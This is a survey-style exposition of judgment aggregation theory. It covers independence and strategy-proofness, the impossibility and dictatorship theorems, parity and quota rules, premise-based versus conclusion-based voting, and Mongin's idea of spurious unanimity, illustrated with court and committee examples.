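Majority voting decides each proposition by the votes on that proposition alone, a property called independence. A group whose majority judgments can conflict might try to keep independence and change only how many votes a proposition needs or whose votes count. Committees, legislatures and referendums already vote on questions one at a time, and Dietrich and List (2013), in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, find it natural that a group's judgment on a proposition should depend on its members' judgments on it. The main argument for independence, though, is that it helps protect against strategic voting.

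### Protection from strategic voting

If the court in the contract case votes only on the two conditions (premise-based voting) and everyone is honest, it finds the defendant liable. Judge 3, who sees a breach but no contract, thinks this verdict is wrong and can prevent it by voting against the breach. The court then finds a contract but no breach, and the defendant wins. Judge 2 can do the same by voting against the contract. If the judges voted directly on liability, neither judge would gain by lying.

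These judges can *manipulate* the rule in the sense that Dietrich and List define in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007). A member can manipulate a rule on a proposition if the group's verdict on it differs from the member's own and the member could reverse the group's verdict by submitting a different judgment set. Dietrich and List prove that a rule defined for every profile is immune to manipulation if and only if it satisfies independence and *monotonicity*. Monotonicity means that the group never drops a proposition because one more member accepts it.

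These conditions protect a vote from manipulation because, under independence, a judge can influence the verdict on liability only through the vote on liability, and under monotonicity, a vote against one's own view never helps that view. Independence is also necessary for this protection. Suppose that the same members accept a proposition s in two profiles, but the group accepts s in only one of them. If we turn the first profile into the second by changing one member's judgment set at a time, then at some step the group's verdict on s changes although that member's view of s does not. Before or after that step, the group disagrees with the member about s, and the member can change the group's verdict by submitting the judgment set from the other side of the step.

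Judges who can manipulate the outcome do not always have a reason to. Endriss shows that under independence and monotonicity, judges who want the court to disagree with them on as few questions as possible have no reason to manipulate. Others may. Dietrich and List imagine the owner of an oil company who believes that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming but wants the group to deny it, because acceptance would raise the company's taxes. Under majority voting, this person has good reason to lie. Dietrich and List also find that if members care only about the conclusion, premise-based voting and a direct vote on the conclusion produce the same judgments in equilibrium. In the contract case, Judges 2 and 3 would then vote against both conditions, and the defendant would win.

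The link between independence and honest voting also holds for questions with numerical answers. Suppose three experts estimate a country's output per worker at 116, 87 and 106 thousand euros. The average is 103, and the first expert could raise it to 116 by reporting 155. If the group takes the median, 106, the first expert cannot change the result by exaggerating. Dietrich and List (2026) call a rule manipulable if a member can move the group's value towards their own by misreporting. They prove that a non-manipulable rule defined for every profile must decide each question separately. They also prove that such a rule's outcome must not change when another member adopts it.

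### The clash with consistent majorities

Independence and majority preservation together force the three judges' court into contradiction. Judges 1 and 2 accept the contract (p) in the original case. In a profile where Judges 1 and 2 both hold {p, q, r} and Judge 3 denies everything, the majority set is {p, q, r}, so a majority-preserving court adopts it and accepts p. The same judges accept p in both profiles, so by independence the court must accept p in the original case. A similar comparison, with Judges 1 and 3 as the majority, forces it to accept the breach (q). For liability (r), the comparison is with a profile where Judge 1 holds {p, q, r} and Judges 2 and 3 deny everything. The court rejects r there, and only Judge 1 accepts r in either profile, so the court must also reject r in the original case. It therefore ends up with {p, q, not-r}, the inconsistent set it was trying to avoid.

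The argument works for any agenda and any group with an odd number of members. Let s be a proposition that some rational judgment sets contain and others do not.

- Take any profile, and let C be the camp of members who accept s.
- Choose a rational judgment set J that contains s and another, K, that contains not-s. Form a new profile in which everyone in C holds J and everyone else holds K.
- The majority set of the new profile is the judgment set of the larger camp. It is consistent, so the group must adopt it. The group therefore accepts s exactly when C is a majority.
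- The same members accept s in both profiles, so by independence the group's verdict on s in the original profile is the same.

A rule that satisfies both conditions must therefore decide every proposition by majority vote. If the agenda has a minimal inconsistent set of three or more propositions, majority voting gives an inconsistent outcome on some profile, so no rule with rational outcomes satisfies both conditions. The proof uses only profiles in which more than half of the members hold the same judgment set, so even Cariani's block preservation is incompatible with independence.

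It follows that every majority-preserving rule with rational outcomes on such an agenda leaves some member an opening for strategic voting. In the contract case, the original profile provides one whatever the court decides:

| The court finds | Who can manipulate | How |
|---|---|---|
| contract, breach, liable | Judge 3, on liability | denies the breach, so that the majority set becomes {p, not-q, not-r} |
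| contract, no breach, not liable | Judge 3, on the breach | submits Judge 1's opinion, so that two judges hold {p, q, r} |
| no contract, breach, not liable | Judge 2, on the contract | submits Judge 1's opinion |
| no contract, no breach, not liable | Judge 1, on the contract | submits Judge 2's opinion |

Judges would have little reason to take some of these opportunities. In the second row, Judge 3 prevails on the breach only by making the court find the defendant liable, a verdict Judge 3 thinks is wrong.

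Independence also clashes with conditions that do not mention majorities, as List and Pettit's 2002 theorem shows for anonymity and neutrality together. Endriss gives a short proof for agendas that contain p, q and "p and q". On a court of eleven, let five judges accept both p and q, one only p, one only q, and four neither. Six judges then accept p, six accept q, and six deny "p and q". Under the three conditions, whether the court accepts a judgment depends only on how many judges support it, so the court must accept all three of these judgments or none. Accepting all three is inconsistent, and so is accepting none, which means denying p, denying q and accepting "p and q". The same construction works for every odd number of judges from three upwards.

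### How unanimity leads to dictatorship

A group could give up on following majorities and ask only that the rule respect unanimity. For elections in which voters rank three or more alternatives, the version of Arrow's impossibility theorem without ties holds that only dictatorships satisfy independence and the Pareto principle. Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, identified all the agendas on which only dictatorships satisfy independence and respect unanimity.

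Dokow and Holzman prove that dictatorships are the only rules with rational outcomes that satisfy independence and full unanimity if and only if the agenda is both totally blocked and pair-negatable. Dietrich and List had independently proved the "if" part. A proposition s *leads to* t if some minimal inconsistent set contains both s and not-t, so anyone who accepts s and the rest of that set must accept t. In the contract case, p leads to r, because a judge who accepts the contract and the breach must find the defendant liable. An agenda is *totally blocked* if a chain of these steps runs from every proposition to every other, including its own negation. It is *pair-negatable* if negating two propositions in some minimal inconsistent set makes the set consistent.

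The proof uses *decisive* sets of members. A set is decisive for a proposition s if the group accepts s whenever exactly the members of that set accept it. Independence ensures that these sets determine the rule completely.

If s leads to t, any set D that is decisive for s is also decisive for t. Suppose the members of D accept s and t, everyone else rejects both, and everyone accepts the remaining propositions in the minimal inconsistent set that connects s to t. The group accepts s because D is decisive for it, and accepts the remaining propositions by unanimity, so consistency forces it to accept t as well. Only D accepts t, so D is decisive for t. On a totally blocked agenda, chains of such links connect every proposition to every other, so the same sets are decisive for all of them.

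Any decisive set D of two or more people also contains a smaller decisive set. A totally blocked agenda always has a minimal inconsistent set with at least three members, say a, b, c and perhaps others. Split D into two parts, and suppose the first part accepts everything in the inconsistent set except a, the second everything except b, and the people outside D everything except c. The group accepts c, because exactly the members of D accept it, and it accepts any propositions beyond a, b and c, because everyone does. If neither part of D were decisive, the group would also accept a and b, and so the whole inconsistent set. Group judgments must be consistent, so at least one part is decisive. The group as a whole is decisive by unanimity, so repeated splitting leads to a single person who is decisive alone.

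This person is not yet a dictator, because the group might drop a proposition when others join in supporting it. Pair-negatability rules this out. Let a and b be the two propositions in the inconsistent set that can be negated together, and suppose that D is decisive but a larger set E, which includes D, is not. Let D accept a and reject b, let the rest of E reject both, let everyone else reject a and accept b, and let everyone accept the rest of the inconsistent set. The group accepts a because D is decisive, and it accepts b because E, the set of people who reject b, is not decisive. It also accepts the rest, so it has accepted an inconsistent set. A decisive set therefore stays decisive when it grows, and the single decisive person is a dictator.

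Rankings of three or more alternatives meet both agenda conditions, which gives Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties. The contract agenda does not, but it would if the court also had to decide whether *at least one* of the two conditions for liability holds, and then only dictatorships would remain. The same happens if the law on liability is added as a proposition that judges may reject, provided that "if and only if" has its ordinary logical meaning.

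Agendas that are totally blocked but not pair-negatable allow one strange exception, the *parity rule*. Suppose three voters judge p, q and "p if and only if q". Under this rule, the group accepts a proposition exactly when an odd number of voters accept it.

| | p | q | p if and only if q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Voter 2 | yes | no | no |
| Voter 3 | no | yes | no |
| Yes votes | 2 | 2 | 1 |
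| Majority | yes | yes | no |
| Parity rule | no | no | yes |

The majority verdicts are inconsistent, but the parity rule's are consistent. The rational judgment sets on this agenda are exactly those with one or three yeses. Three voters therefore cast an odd number of yes votes in total, so an odd number of propositions receive an odd count. The rule accepts those propositions, so its verdicts are always rational. It satisfies independence and anonymity, and it respects unanimity because a unanimous yes gives an odd count, three, and a unanimous no gives an even count, zero.

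It is still a bad way to decide. In the table, it overrules all three majorities and produces a position that nobody holds. If two voters agree on everything, their votes add either zero or two to each count, so the outcome is the third voter's opinion. For example, if Voter 2 adopted Voter 1's opinion, the yes votes would be 2, 3 and 2, and the group would adopt Voter 3's opinion. The rule also violates monotonicity, which invites strategic voting. If the group is about to reject p, a voter who accepts p can make the group accept it by voting against p.

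Dokow and Holzman prove that, on totally blocked agendas that are not pair-negatable, the only independent rules with rational outcomes that respect unanimity are parity rules, applied to the whole group or to a fixed subset with an odd number of members. An agenda fails to be pair-negatable exactly when all its propositions can be expressed using only "not" and "if and only if", so this way of avoiding dictatorship is rare as well as unattractive. It is unavailable to a group that insists on monotonicity, because Nehring and Puppe showed in 2002 that total blockedness is then enough to leave only dictatorships. *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (2025) extends the theory to independent rules that need not respect unanimity.

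### Agendas that allow equal members

On the original contract agenda, a court can decide each question separately without a dictator. Denying one proposition on this agenda leads only to denying others, so the agenda is not totally blocked. The court could find a contract, a breach or liability only if every judge does, and otherwise deny it. Its verdicts are always consistent, because all the judges accept liability exactly when all of them accept both conditions. In the original case, this court would find neither a contract nor a breach, although two of the three judges accept each. According to Dokow and Holzman, every independent rule that respects unanimity and has rational outcomes on this agenda takes this form, though it may require unanimity only within a fixed subset of the judges and ignore the rest.

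The ministers can use a similar rule for their three propositions about the deficit and health care. Following Dietrich and List, the government can accept that it can afford a deficit only if every minister does, and accept each of the other two propositions if at least one minister does. In List's example, where the ministers split into thirds, the government then denies that it can afford a deficit, though two thirds of them believe it can, and decides to spend more, though two thirds oppose this.

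These rules treat members equally by giving each a veto. On the contract agenda, every independent rule that respects unanimity gives at least one judge a veto. "No contract", "no breach" and "not liable" lead to one another through chains of inferences, so the same sets of judges are decisive for all three, and by the splitting argument, a single judge is again decisive for them. If this judge denies the contract, the breach and the liability, so does the court, even if a hundred other judges find the defendant liable. Independence can therefore conflict with near-unanimity as well as with majorities.

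Dietrich and List characterize the agendas on which such problems are unavoidable. For anonymity, the critical property is that the agenda is *blocked*, meaning that some proposition leads by a chain to its negation and back. The same sets of members are then decisive for the proposition and for its negation. If a group with an even number of members splits in half over the proposition, anonymity makes either both halves decisive or neither, so the group must either accept both the proposition and its negation or reject both.

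A version of their example shows that an agenda can rule out anonymity without forcing a dictatorship. A committee has to decide whether to appoint a candidate, whether to appoint her full-time, whether to appoint her part-time, and whether to appoint her with a research budget. Here "appoint" leads to "full-time", given that part-time is ruled out. "Full-time" leads to "not part-time", which leads to "do not appoint", given that full-time is ruled out. A similar chain leads from "do not appoint" back to "appoint", so the agenda is blocked, and no even-sized committee can treat its members equally while deciding each question separately and respecting unanimity. Such a committee can still avoid having a dictator, for example by letting Member 1 decide the first three questions alone and granting the budget only if Members 1 and 2 both want it.

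Groups with an odd number of members can sometimes avoid the impossibility result, as the parity rule shows, but the exact condition under which they can is complicated. The results in the table assume independence, full unanimity and rational outcomes.

| Further requirement | No rule meets it if and only if |
|---|---|
| No dictator | the agenda is totally blocked and pair-negatable |
| No dictator, and monotonicity | the agenda is totally blocked |
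| Anonymity, for every group size | the agenda is blocked |
| No veto for any single member, in large groups | two propositions that are not equivalent lead to each other by chains |
| No dictator, and respect for unanimous agreement on what members' judgments imply | some minimal inconsistent set has three or more members |

The last row strengthens unanimity. In the contract case, all three judges are committed to the view that at least one of the conditions holds, although that proposition is not on the agenda. The court that requires unanimity denies both conditions, which contradicts this shared view. Dietrich and List prove that if a rule must also respect such implied agreements, dictatorships are the only rules left for any agenda where majority verdicts can conflict.

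### Supermajority thresholds

All these results require the group to answer every question. Without that requirement, it can decide each proposition separately and remain consistent by setting a high enough threshold. Under a *uniform quota rule*, the group accepts a proposition if at least m of its n members do. Let z be the number of propositions in the agenda's largest minimal inconsistent set. According to Dietrich and List, the rule's outcomes are consistent on every profile exactly when

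m > n − n/z.

For a court of 30 judges in the contract case, z is 3, so the quota must exceed 20. A quota of 21 is enough because, if the court accepted all of p, q and not-r, the judges would have cast at least 63 votes for these three propositions. That is more than two per judge, so some judge would have accepted all three, which no rational judge does. With a quota of 20, three blocs of ten could each reject a different one of the propositions, and all three would pass. Larger minimal inconsistent sets require higher quotas. For the same court, the quota is 26 for a claim with five conditions and 28 for a ranking of ten alternatives.

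The quota can leave propositions undecided. For three judges the quota is all three, so the court in the original case decides nothing. Even when a court accepts both conditions for liability, it may not reach the conclusion that follows from them. Suppose that 12 of the 30 judges accept both conditions, nine accept only the contract and nine only the breach. With a quota of 21, the court finds that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it. But only 12 judges find the defendant liable and only 18 find the opposite, so the court has no verdict on liability. That might be acceptable for an expert panel that can report which points it has settled, but a court has to decide who wins.

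Requiring the group to accept whatever follows from its judgments concentrates power again. Fioravanti, Kurata and Stamatis (2026), in *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships*, recall earlier findings that groups under this requirement that may leave questions open become oligarchies, in which a fixed set of members decides whatever they agree on.

Quota rules are nevertheless the only options for a group that wants to treat its members equally and have them vote honestly. Endriss proves that a rule satisfies anonymity, independence and monotonicity if and only if it is a quota rule, possibly with a different quota for each proposition. The court that requires unanimity to find a contract, a breach or liability uses such a rule, with a quota of one vote for each denial. If a group with an odd number of members also wants neutrality and exactly one verdict on every question,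 majority voting is the only option.

### Numbers, categories and necessity

The same difficulties arise when questions have more than two possible answers. Dietrich and List give the example of three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two.

| | Output per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) |
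|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |

Each expert's estimates are consistent, but the medians are not, because 106 thousand times 26 million is 2,756 billion, which differs from the median GDP estimate. The averages are also inconsistent, since the first two imply a GDP of 3,090 billion and the average GDP estimate is about 3,016 billion.

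Dietrich and List's Theorem 1 applies whenever three or more questions are connected in a way that does not reduce to connections between pairs. In such problems, no rule that accepts all profiles and gives consistent answers can satisfy anonymity, independence for each question, *reinforcement monotonicity* and *pairwise neutrality*. Reinforcement monotonicity means that the group's position does not change when a member switches to it. Pairwise neutrality applies when the group is split into two camps, each with a single position. If one camp gets its way, it must still do so when the camps exchange positions.

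These conditions favor large camps, much as majority preservation does. Suppose that an odd group splits in two and the smaller camp prevails. Members of the larger camp could join it one by one without changing the outcome, until the camps had swapped sizes. The camp that is now smaller would then lose, even though anonymity and pairwise neutrality require a camp of that size to win. So if either camp prevails, it must be the larger one.

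Theorem 3 replaces independence and reinforcement monotonicity with the requirement that no member can ever manipulate the outcome, which is also impossible to satisfy on the same problems. This follows directly because non-manipulability implies both conditions. It may therefore be impossible to combine expert forecasts of connected quantities without giving the experts a chance to exaggerate. Whether they would exaggerate depends on how much they know about one another's estimates and how much they care about being truthful.

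Sorting objects into categories also leads to dictatorship. In a 2016 theorem by Maniquet and Mongin, each person puts every object in one category and no category may stay empty. With three or more categories, independence and unanimity leave only dictatorships. Fioravanti and colleagues let the group put an object in several categories, so that a city's greening project could count as both "biodiversity" and "climate". Under further conditions, which let single members secure a category, the group assigns a category whenever at least one member of a fixed "junta" proposes it. If all members must count equally, the group has to accept every category that anyone proposes, which avoids dictatorship but does not choose between the proposals.

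Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, ask whether a group would do better if it judged only what is necessary, not plain facts. In modal logic, "necessarily p" is true at a possible world if p is true at every world accessible from it. Suppose that four worlds, numbered 0 to 3, form a ring in which each has access only to the next. The judges are outside the ring and have access to worlds 0 and 1. For them, "necessarily p" means that p holds at 0 and 1, and "necessarily necessarily p" means that it holds at 1 and 2. Adding a third "necessarily" gives 2 and 3, and a fourth gives 3 and 0. Anyone who accepts the first and third of these propositions must accept the other two, since p then holds throughout the ring, so one fact and one operator are enough to create the three-way connections that cause trouble.

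Nagai and Ono prove that on this and many larger rings, dictatorships are the only rules with rational outcomes that satisfy unanimity and *positive-negative neutrality*. This condition requires that if the people who accept a proposition in one profile are exactly those who reject it in another, the group accepts it in the first if and only if it rejects it in the second. The condition is stronger than independence, which would not be enough for the theorem. For example, a group that accepts each of the four propositions only when all its members do is always consistent, since it in effect takes p to be true at exactly the worlds where every member does. That rule satisfies independence and unanimity and has no dictator, but it treats acceptance and rejection differently.

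### Whether the votes on a proposition are enough

So many impossibility theorems rest on independence that one may doubt whether it is worth defending. Even Dietrich and List wonder in their 2026 paper why a panel's GDP estimate should ignore what the experts think about productivity and employment. Mongin (2008), in *Factoring out the impossibility of logical aggregation*, accepts that the best defence of independence is that it protects against manipulation, but he thinks the condition may still be called irrational. People have reasons for their judgments, and independence requires the group to ignore those reasons even when other propositions on the agenda express them. For example, people may agree that either the budget should be balanced or marijuana should be legalized, some because they want the first and others because they want the second. Mongin thinks a society should know how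 its members feel about each part before it endorses the whole.

He objects even more strongly to neutrality. If two people disagree in the same way about the budget and about marijuana, and society sides with the first about the budget, neutrality requires it to side with the first about marijuana too. On a totally blocked agenda, someone who accepts independence and unanimity cannot avoid this by rejecting neutrality, because those two conditions together make the same groups of people decisive for every proposition.

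Mongin's own proposal limits independence to the simplest propositions on the agenda. Dietrich (2015) goes further in *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others*, arguing that the right limits vary with the subject. Suppose three people grade a politician as excellent, good or bad, and the group adopts the median grade. If the grades are excellent, good and bad, the group accepts "she is good". If the third person changes from bad to excellent, the median becomes excellent, and the group rejects "she is good". In both cases, only the second person accepts that proposition, so the rule violates independence, even though it uses only the grades that people gave this politician. Dietrich calls it "utterly implausible" to exclude such rules.

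His alternative starts from a relation of *relevance* between propositions. The group's verdict on a proposition may depend only on the members' judgments on the propositions relevant to it. If each proposition is relevant only to itself, this is ordinary independence. If all propositions about the same politician are relevant to one another, the group may use the median grade. For rankings with ties, a suitable relevance relation gives Arrow's condition, under which the comparison of x with y may depend on all the members' judgments about x and y. In a court, the contract and the breach can be relevant to liability without liability being relevant to them.

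Some impossibilities remain under the weaker condition. For certain agendas and relevance relations, Dietrich shows that only degenerate rules satisfy both this condition and a cautious form of unanimity, which applies only when people agree on a proposition and on the reasons for it. One of his theorems includes Arrow's as a special case. If everything were relevant to everything, the condition would exclude nothing, so its value depends on having good grounds for saying what is relevant to what. Legal doctrine often supplies those grounds. For the ministers, it is less clear whether their views on the deficit should settle their views on health care, or the other way round.

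A group that uses wider relevance also gives up some protection against tactical voting. By Dietrich and List's theorem, whenever the verdict on liability responds to the judges' views on the contract or the breach, a judge can sometimes change the verdict by misreporting their view on one of these questions. Judges who must publish reasoned opinions, and who care about the reasons they give, have less to gain from this than committee members who vote secretly and want only a particular result.

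## Deciding the reasons before the conclusion

If legal doctrine specifies which questions bear on liability, a court can vote on those questions and deduce the verdict from the answers. Under the *premise-based rule*, a group takes some propositions on the agenda as premises, decides each by majority vote, and accepts whatever follows. In the contract case, the premises are that there was a contract and that the defendant breached it. A majority of the three judges accepts each premise, so the court finds the defendant liable. Under the *conclusion-based rule*, the judges vote only on liability, and the defendant wins.

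The main argument for the premise-based rule is that it lets a group justify its decision. A court that uses the rule to find a defendant liable can cite majority support for both a valid contract and a breach. A conclusion-based court that rejects liability cannot justify its decision this way when most of its judges believe there was a contract and most believe the defendant broke it. This problem does not arise when such a court finds the defendant liable, because every judge in the majority then accepts both conditions.

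Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, links this argument to theories of democracy that base the legitimacy of political decisions on public debate about reasons. He also thinks it natural to decide premises separately when the evidence for them is distinct. For example, a judge's view on whether a driver had a duty of care is no evidence about whether the driver's carelessness caused the injury. Mongin's complaint that independence makes a group ignore its members' reasons has less force here, because the group votes separately only on the reasons.

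In *Justifiable Group Choice*, Nehring and Puppe (2009) look for a compromise in which the group decides by majority vote but must justify its decision by collective verdicts on the criteria. In the contract case, no rule that decides each question separately can do this. It becomes possible if the law leaves the judges some discretion. In one of their examples, a defendant who did not commit the act is not liable, and one who committed it without special circumstances is liable, but if the defendant committed it under special circumstances, the judges may decide either way. The court can then settle the act and the liability by majority vote, and find that there were no special circumstances only if every judge agrees.

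These verdicts are always consistent. Anyone who votes for liability must think that the defendant committed the act, so if a majority votes for liability, a majority also accepts the act. If the court denies special circumstances, every judge does, so each judge who accepts the act also accepts liability. The drawback is that one judge can make the court recognize special circumstances that the other judges deny, even when the majority verdicts are consistent.

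### Respect for consistent majorities

The premise-based rule overrules a majority in the contract case, but it is majority-preserving under three conditions. The premises must be independent, so that every combination of answers to them is possible, they must settle every other proposition on the agenda, and the group must have an odd number of members. The proof is short:

- In an odd group, either a premise or its negation has a majority. Let S be the set of these winning verdicts. S is consistent because the premises are independent.
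- S settles everything else, so the rule returns S together with what S entails.
- The majority set M contains S and, since no votes are tied, an answer to every other question. If M is consistent, none of its answers can contradict what S entails. M is therefore exactly the outcome of the rule.

The contract and the breach meet the first two conditions. Two of the ministers' propositions do not: that the government can afford a deficit, and that it should spend more on health care if it can. In the earlier table of five ministers, Ministers 3 and 5 agree on both but disagree about whether to spend more. Whether the government can afford a deficit and whether it should spend more would serve as premises, since in ordinary logic they determine whether the conditional is true. The choice of premises determines which majority is overruled. In List's example with three equal groups of ministers,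 these premises would lead the government to find that it can afford a deficit, decline to spend more, and reject the conditional, which two thirds of the ministers accept.

In a group with an even number of members, breaking ties on the reasons can produce a conclusion that every member rejects. If Judges 2 and 3 sit alone, they split on whether there was a contract and whether it was breached. A court that broke both ties in the plaintiff's favor would find the defendant liable, although both judges reject liability.

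### Overruling everyone

With three premises, the rule can overrule a unanimous group even when no vote is tied. In Nehring's example, a court must award damages if and only if the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent, and caused the damage through that negligence.

| | Duty | Negligence | Causation | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
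| Judge 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Premise-based rule | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If three judges each reject a different one of three premises, every premise passes by two votes to one, and the court awards damages that all three judges would refuse. Such cases are rare if all 512 possible profiles are equally likely. Majority verdicts are inconsistent in 42 profiles, and in 6 of these the judges unanimously reject damages. With ten premises, up to nine tenths of a larger group can accept each premise while nobody accepts the conclusion.

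Two premises cannot produce this result under majority voting. If majorities accept both, some member belongs to both majorities, and that member accepts the conclusion. Mongin (2008) checks the other ways of combining two premises. If everyone accepts "p or q", majorities cannot reject both p and q, because some member would then have rejected both. If everyone accepts "p if and only if q", the same people accept p and q, so the two votes have the same result.

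This protection depends on the judges agreeing about the law. If they also vote on whether the law makes a defendant who breaches a contract liable, that becomes a third premise. If each of three judges then rejects a different premise and accepts the other two, all three reject liability, even though a majority accepts each premise and the premises together entail liability.

Whether a group that decides the premises first can overrule a unanimous conclusion also depends on who votes on each premise. Nehring repeats an example from Dietrich and List in which a group leaves each premise to a different expert. Say that one expert decides whether a drug is safe and another whether it works. If the first thinks it safe but useless and the second thinks it effective but dangerous, the group will approve a drug that both would reject. Nehring proves that the sets of people with a say on any two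 premises must overlap if the group is never to overrule a unanimous conclusion. He also rules out weighted majority voting in which members' weights differ between premises, except where the differences never affect a result. A group thus cannot give its engineers extra weight on technical questions and its lawyers extra weight on legal ones without risking overruling a conclusion that all its members share.

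### Protecting unanimous conclusions

If a conclusion requires all of K premises, a group can avoid overruling everyone by requiring more than a share 1 − 1/K of the votes for each premise. This works for the same reason as the quota rules. If all K premises pass, fewer than 1/K of the members reject each one, so at least one member accepts them all. With three premises, each needs more than two thirds of the votes, which in a court of three means unanimity. The rule then no longer preserves majorities, because the court would refuse damages if only two judges accepted all three premises.

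For a conclusion that needs only one of K premises, the threshold must instead be below 1/K. Many standards are more complicated than either of these, and for some, no threshold works. One example is a committee of three deciding on a candidate who should get tenure if she meets at least two of four criteria, A, B, C and D.

- If a criterion needs two or three votes, let the members accept A and B, A and C, and A and D. Each of them supports tenure, but only A passes, so the committee refuses it.
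- If one vote is enough, let the first member accept only A, the second only B, and the third neither. All three oppose tenure, but A and B pass, so the committee grants it.

Using different thresholds for different criteria does not help either, since Nehring proves that only dictatorships avoid the problem. His general result covers standards under which meeting a criterion never counts against a candidate. It applies to rules that decide each premise separately, respect unanimity on it, and never drop it because it gains support. What is possible depends on whether some premise is necessary or sufficient by itself. If one is, it can be set aside and the test repeated on the rest of the standard. This continues until no premises are left or the remaining ones form a core in which none is necessary or sufficient by itself.

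| Standard | Example | Rules that never overrule a unanimous conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No core | a, b and c are all required | suitable thresholds, with no vetoes in large groups |
| The whole standard is a core that two premises can always settle | two of a, b and c | majority voting, and other rules that treat all premises and their denials alike |
| The whole standard is any other core | two of a, b, c and d | dictatorships only |
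| Core that two premises can always settle, plus other premises | a, or two of b, c and d | rules that treat members equally, but always with a veto |
| Any other core, plus other premises | a, or two of b, c, d and e | rules without an overall dictator, but with one person deciding some premise |

Majority voting on the premises is safe for a standard exactly when every positive decision can rest on at most two accepted premises and every negative one on at most two rejected premises. No such standard has more than four premises, so only a dictatorship is safe when a standard has five or more premises and none of them is necessary or sufficient.

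A committee of five illustrates the veto in the fourth row. Two members accept b and c, two accept b and d, and the fifth accepts only a, so all five accept the conclusion. A group that treats its members equally has to decide b, c and d by majority vote, and only b passes. The group can then reach the unanimous conclusion only by accepting a, which has just one vote.

### The theorems on premises and unanimity

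Mongin's 2008 theorem concerns agendas that ask several questions about the same premises. He applies independence only to *atomic* propositions, those without connectives such as "and" or "or", and requires the group to accept any proposition on the agenda, atomic or compound, that all its members accept. On many agendas, dictatorships are still the only rules that meet both conditions.

One of the smallest such agendas contains p, q, r, "at least one of the three holds" and "all three hold". The tort court would face it if, besides deciding on damages, it had to decide whether the plaintiff had established at least one of the three premises. The proof follows the one for full independence, but many of its steps now rely on unanimous agreement on the compound propositions. Suppose that the members of a set D accept p and reject r, everyone else does the reverse, and everyone accepts q and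 denies that all three hold. If D is decisive for p, the court accepts p, q and "not all three", so it must reject r, and D is also decisive for rejecting r. Similar steps show that D is decisive for every premise and for the denial of every premise. Now suppose that one part of D accepts only p, the other part only q, and everyone else only r. The court rejects r but accepts that at least one premise holds, so it must accept p or q, and one part of D is decisive. As in the earlier proof, repeated splitting leads to a single judge, who is a dictator on the premises and therefore on every proposition whose truth they determine.

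The theorem does not apply to agendas with only two atomic propositions, because majority voting on the premises then respects every unanimous verdict if the group has an odd number of members. It also does not apply to agendas with more atomic propositions if no compound proposition joins more than two of them.

Mongin concludes that unanimity is to blame, because he has reduced independence to a form that few would dispute. He supports this with a result that does not use independence. Suppose a group has n members and its agenda contains every "or" statement joining n atomic propositions or their denials. If the group's position differs from every member's, each member accepts some atomic proposition or denial that the group rejects. Every member accepts the "or" statement joining these n items, so by unanimity the group must accept it too, which contradicts its rejection of every part.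 The group must therefore always adopt some member's complete position, so it can never compromise. If unanimity, like independence, applies only to atomic propositions, the premise-based rule becomes available again.

In *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation* (2010), Dietrich and Mongin let any part of the agenda serve as premises. They require independence on the premises and unanimity everywhere. For groups of three or more, every rule with rational outcomes that meets both requirements makes one person a dictator on the premises if and only if the agenda satisfies three conditions:

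- Some minimal inconsistent set contains at least three premises.
- Some minimal inconsistent set becomes consistent if one negates two of its premises.
- A chain of inferences runs from every premise to every other, where each step may use any proposition on the agenda as a further assumption.

If the group may leave questions open but must accept what follows from its judgments, the same conditions imply an oligarchy on the premises. The dictator on the premises also decides everything else if and only if the judgments on the premises always determine the judgments on the rest of the agenda.

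The three-judge tort court meets the first two conditions but fails the third because, as on the contract agenda, denying one premise never leads to accepting another. This is why a high threshold works for that court, and why it stops working after adding "at least one of the three premises holds" to the agenda.

Dietrich and Mongin think that real legal rules often fail the third condition. Denying that a contract and a breach would make someone liable doesn't commit a judge to any view on whether the defendant is liable on other grounds, or to any of the other premises. Courts that can reject the legal rules themselves therefore have options other than dictatorship. Majority voting on the premises is not one of them, because it treats all premises alike, and the first two conditions are enough to cause the problem for any aggregation rule that does so.

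### Agreement for conflicting reasons

These theorems matter less if a group may sometimes overrule its members' unanimous conclusion. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, argues that it may. He calls agreement *spurious* when people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. In his main example, everyone in a poor country with an old way of life wants a free bridge to a richer, rapidly modernizing neighbor. Some want the old way of life to end and expect the bridge to end it. The others treasure the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience.

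Mongin denies that this agreement gives an outside observer, such as an international organization that would pay for the bridge, any reason to build it. He assumes that the observer needs a reason for preferring one option, that a bare preference is not a reason, and that the observer can otherwise draw only on the people's own reasons. Since the two groups' reasons conflict, the observer would need a principle for choosing between them, and unanimity does not provide one. The observer may still favor the bridge, but only by siding with one group.

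The example is persuasive because the two groups agree only as long as one of them is wrong about the facts, though Mongin does not rely on this. If the bridge would end the old way of life, the people who treasure that life would oppose the bridge if they knew. If it would not, the others would lose their reason for wanting it. The same is true of an example in Fleurbaey's (2020) obituary, *Philippe Mongin 1950–2020*, in which two countries agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

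In the tort case, by contrast, learning the truth would not necessarily destroy the judges' agreement, because damages are not due if even one judge is right about the premise he or she rejects. Their unanimity is still weak evidence. Each judge derived the conclusion from the premises, so the three votes against damages add no information to the votes on the premises.

Which verdict is more likely to be correct then depends on the size of the court. Suppose each premise is initially as likely to be true as false, and each judge has a 70 percent chance of being right about each premise, independently of everything else. A premise that wins a two-to-one vote is then 70 percent likely to be true, so all three are true with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, and the judges who unanimously refuse damages are probably right. If nine judges split in the same pattern, each premise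 wins by six votes to three and is about 93 percent likely to be true. Damages are then due with a probability of about 80 percent, although all nine judges would refuse them.

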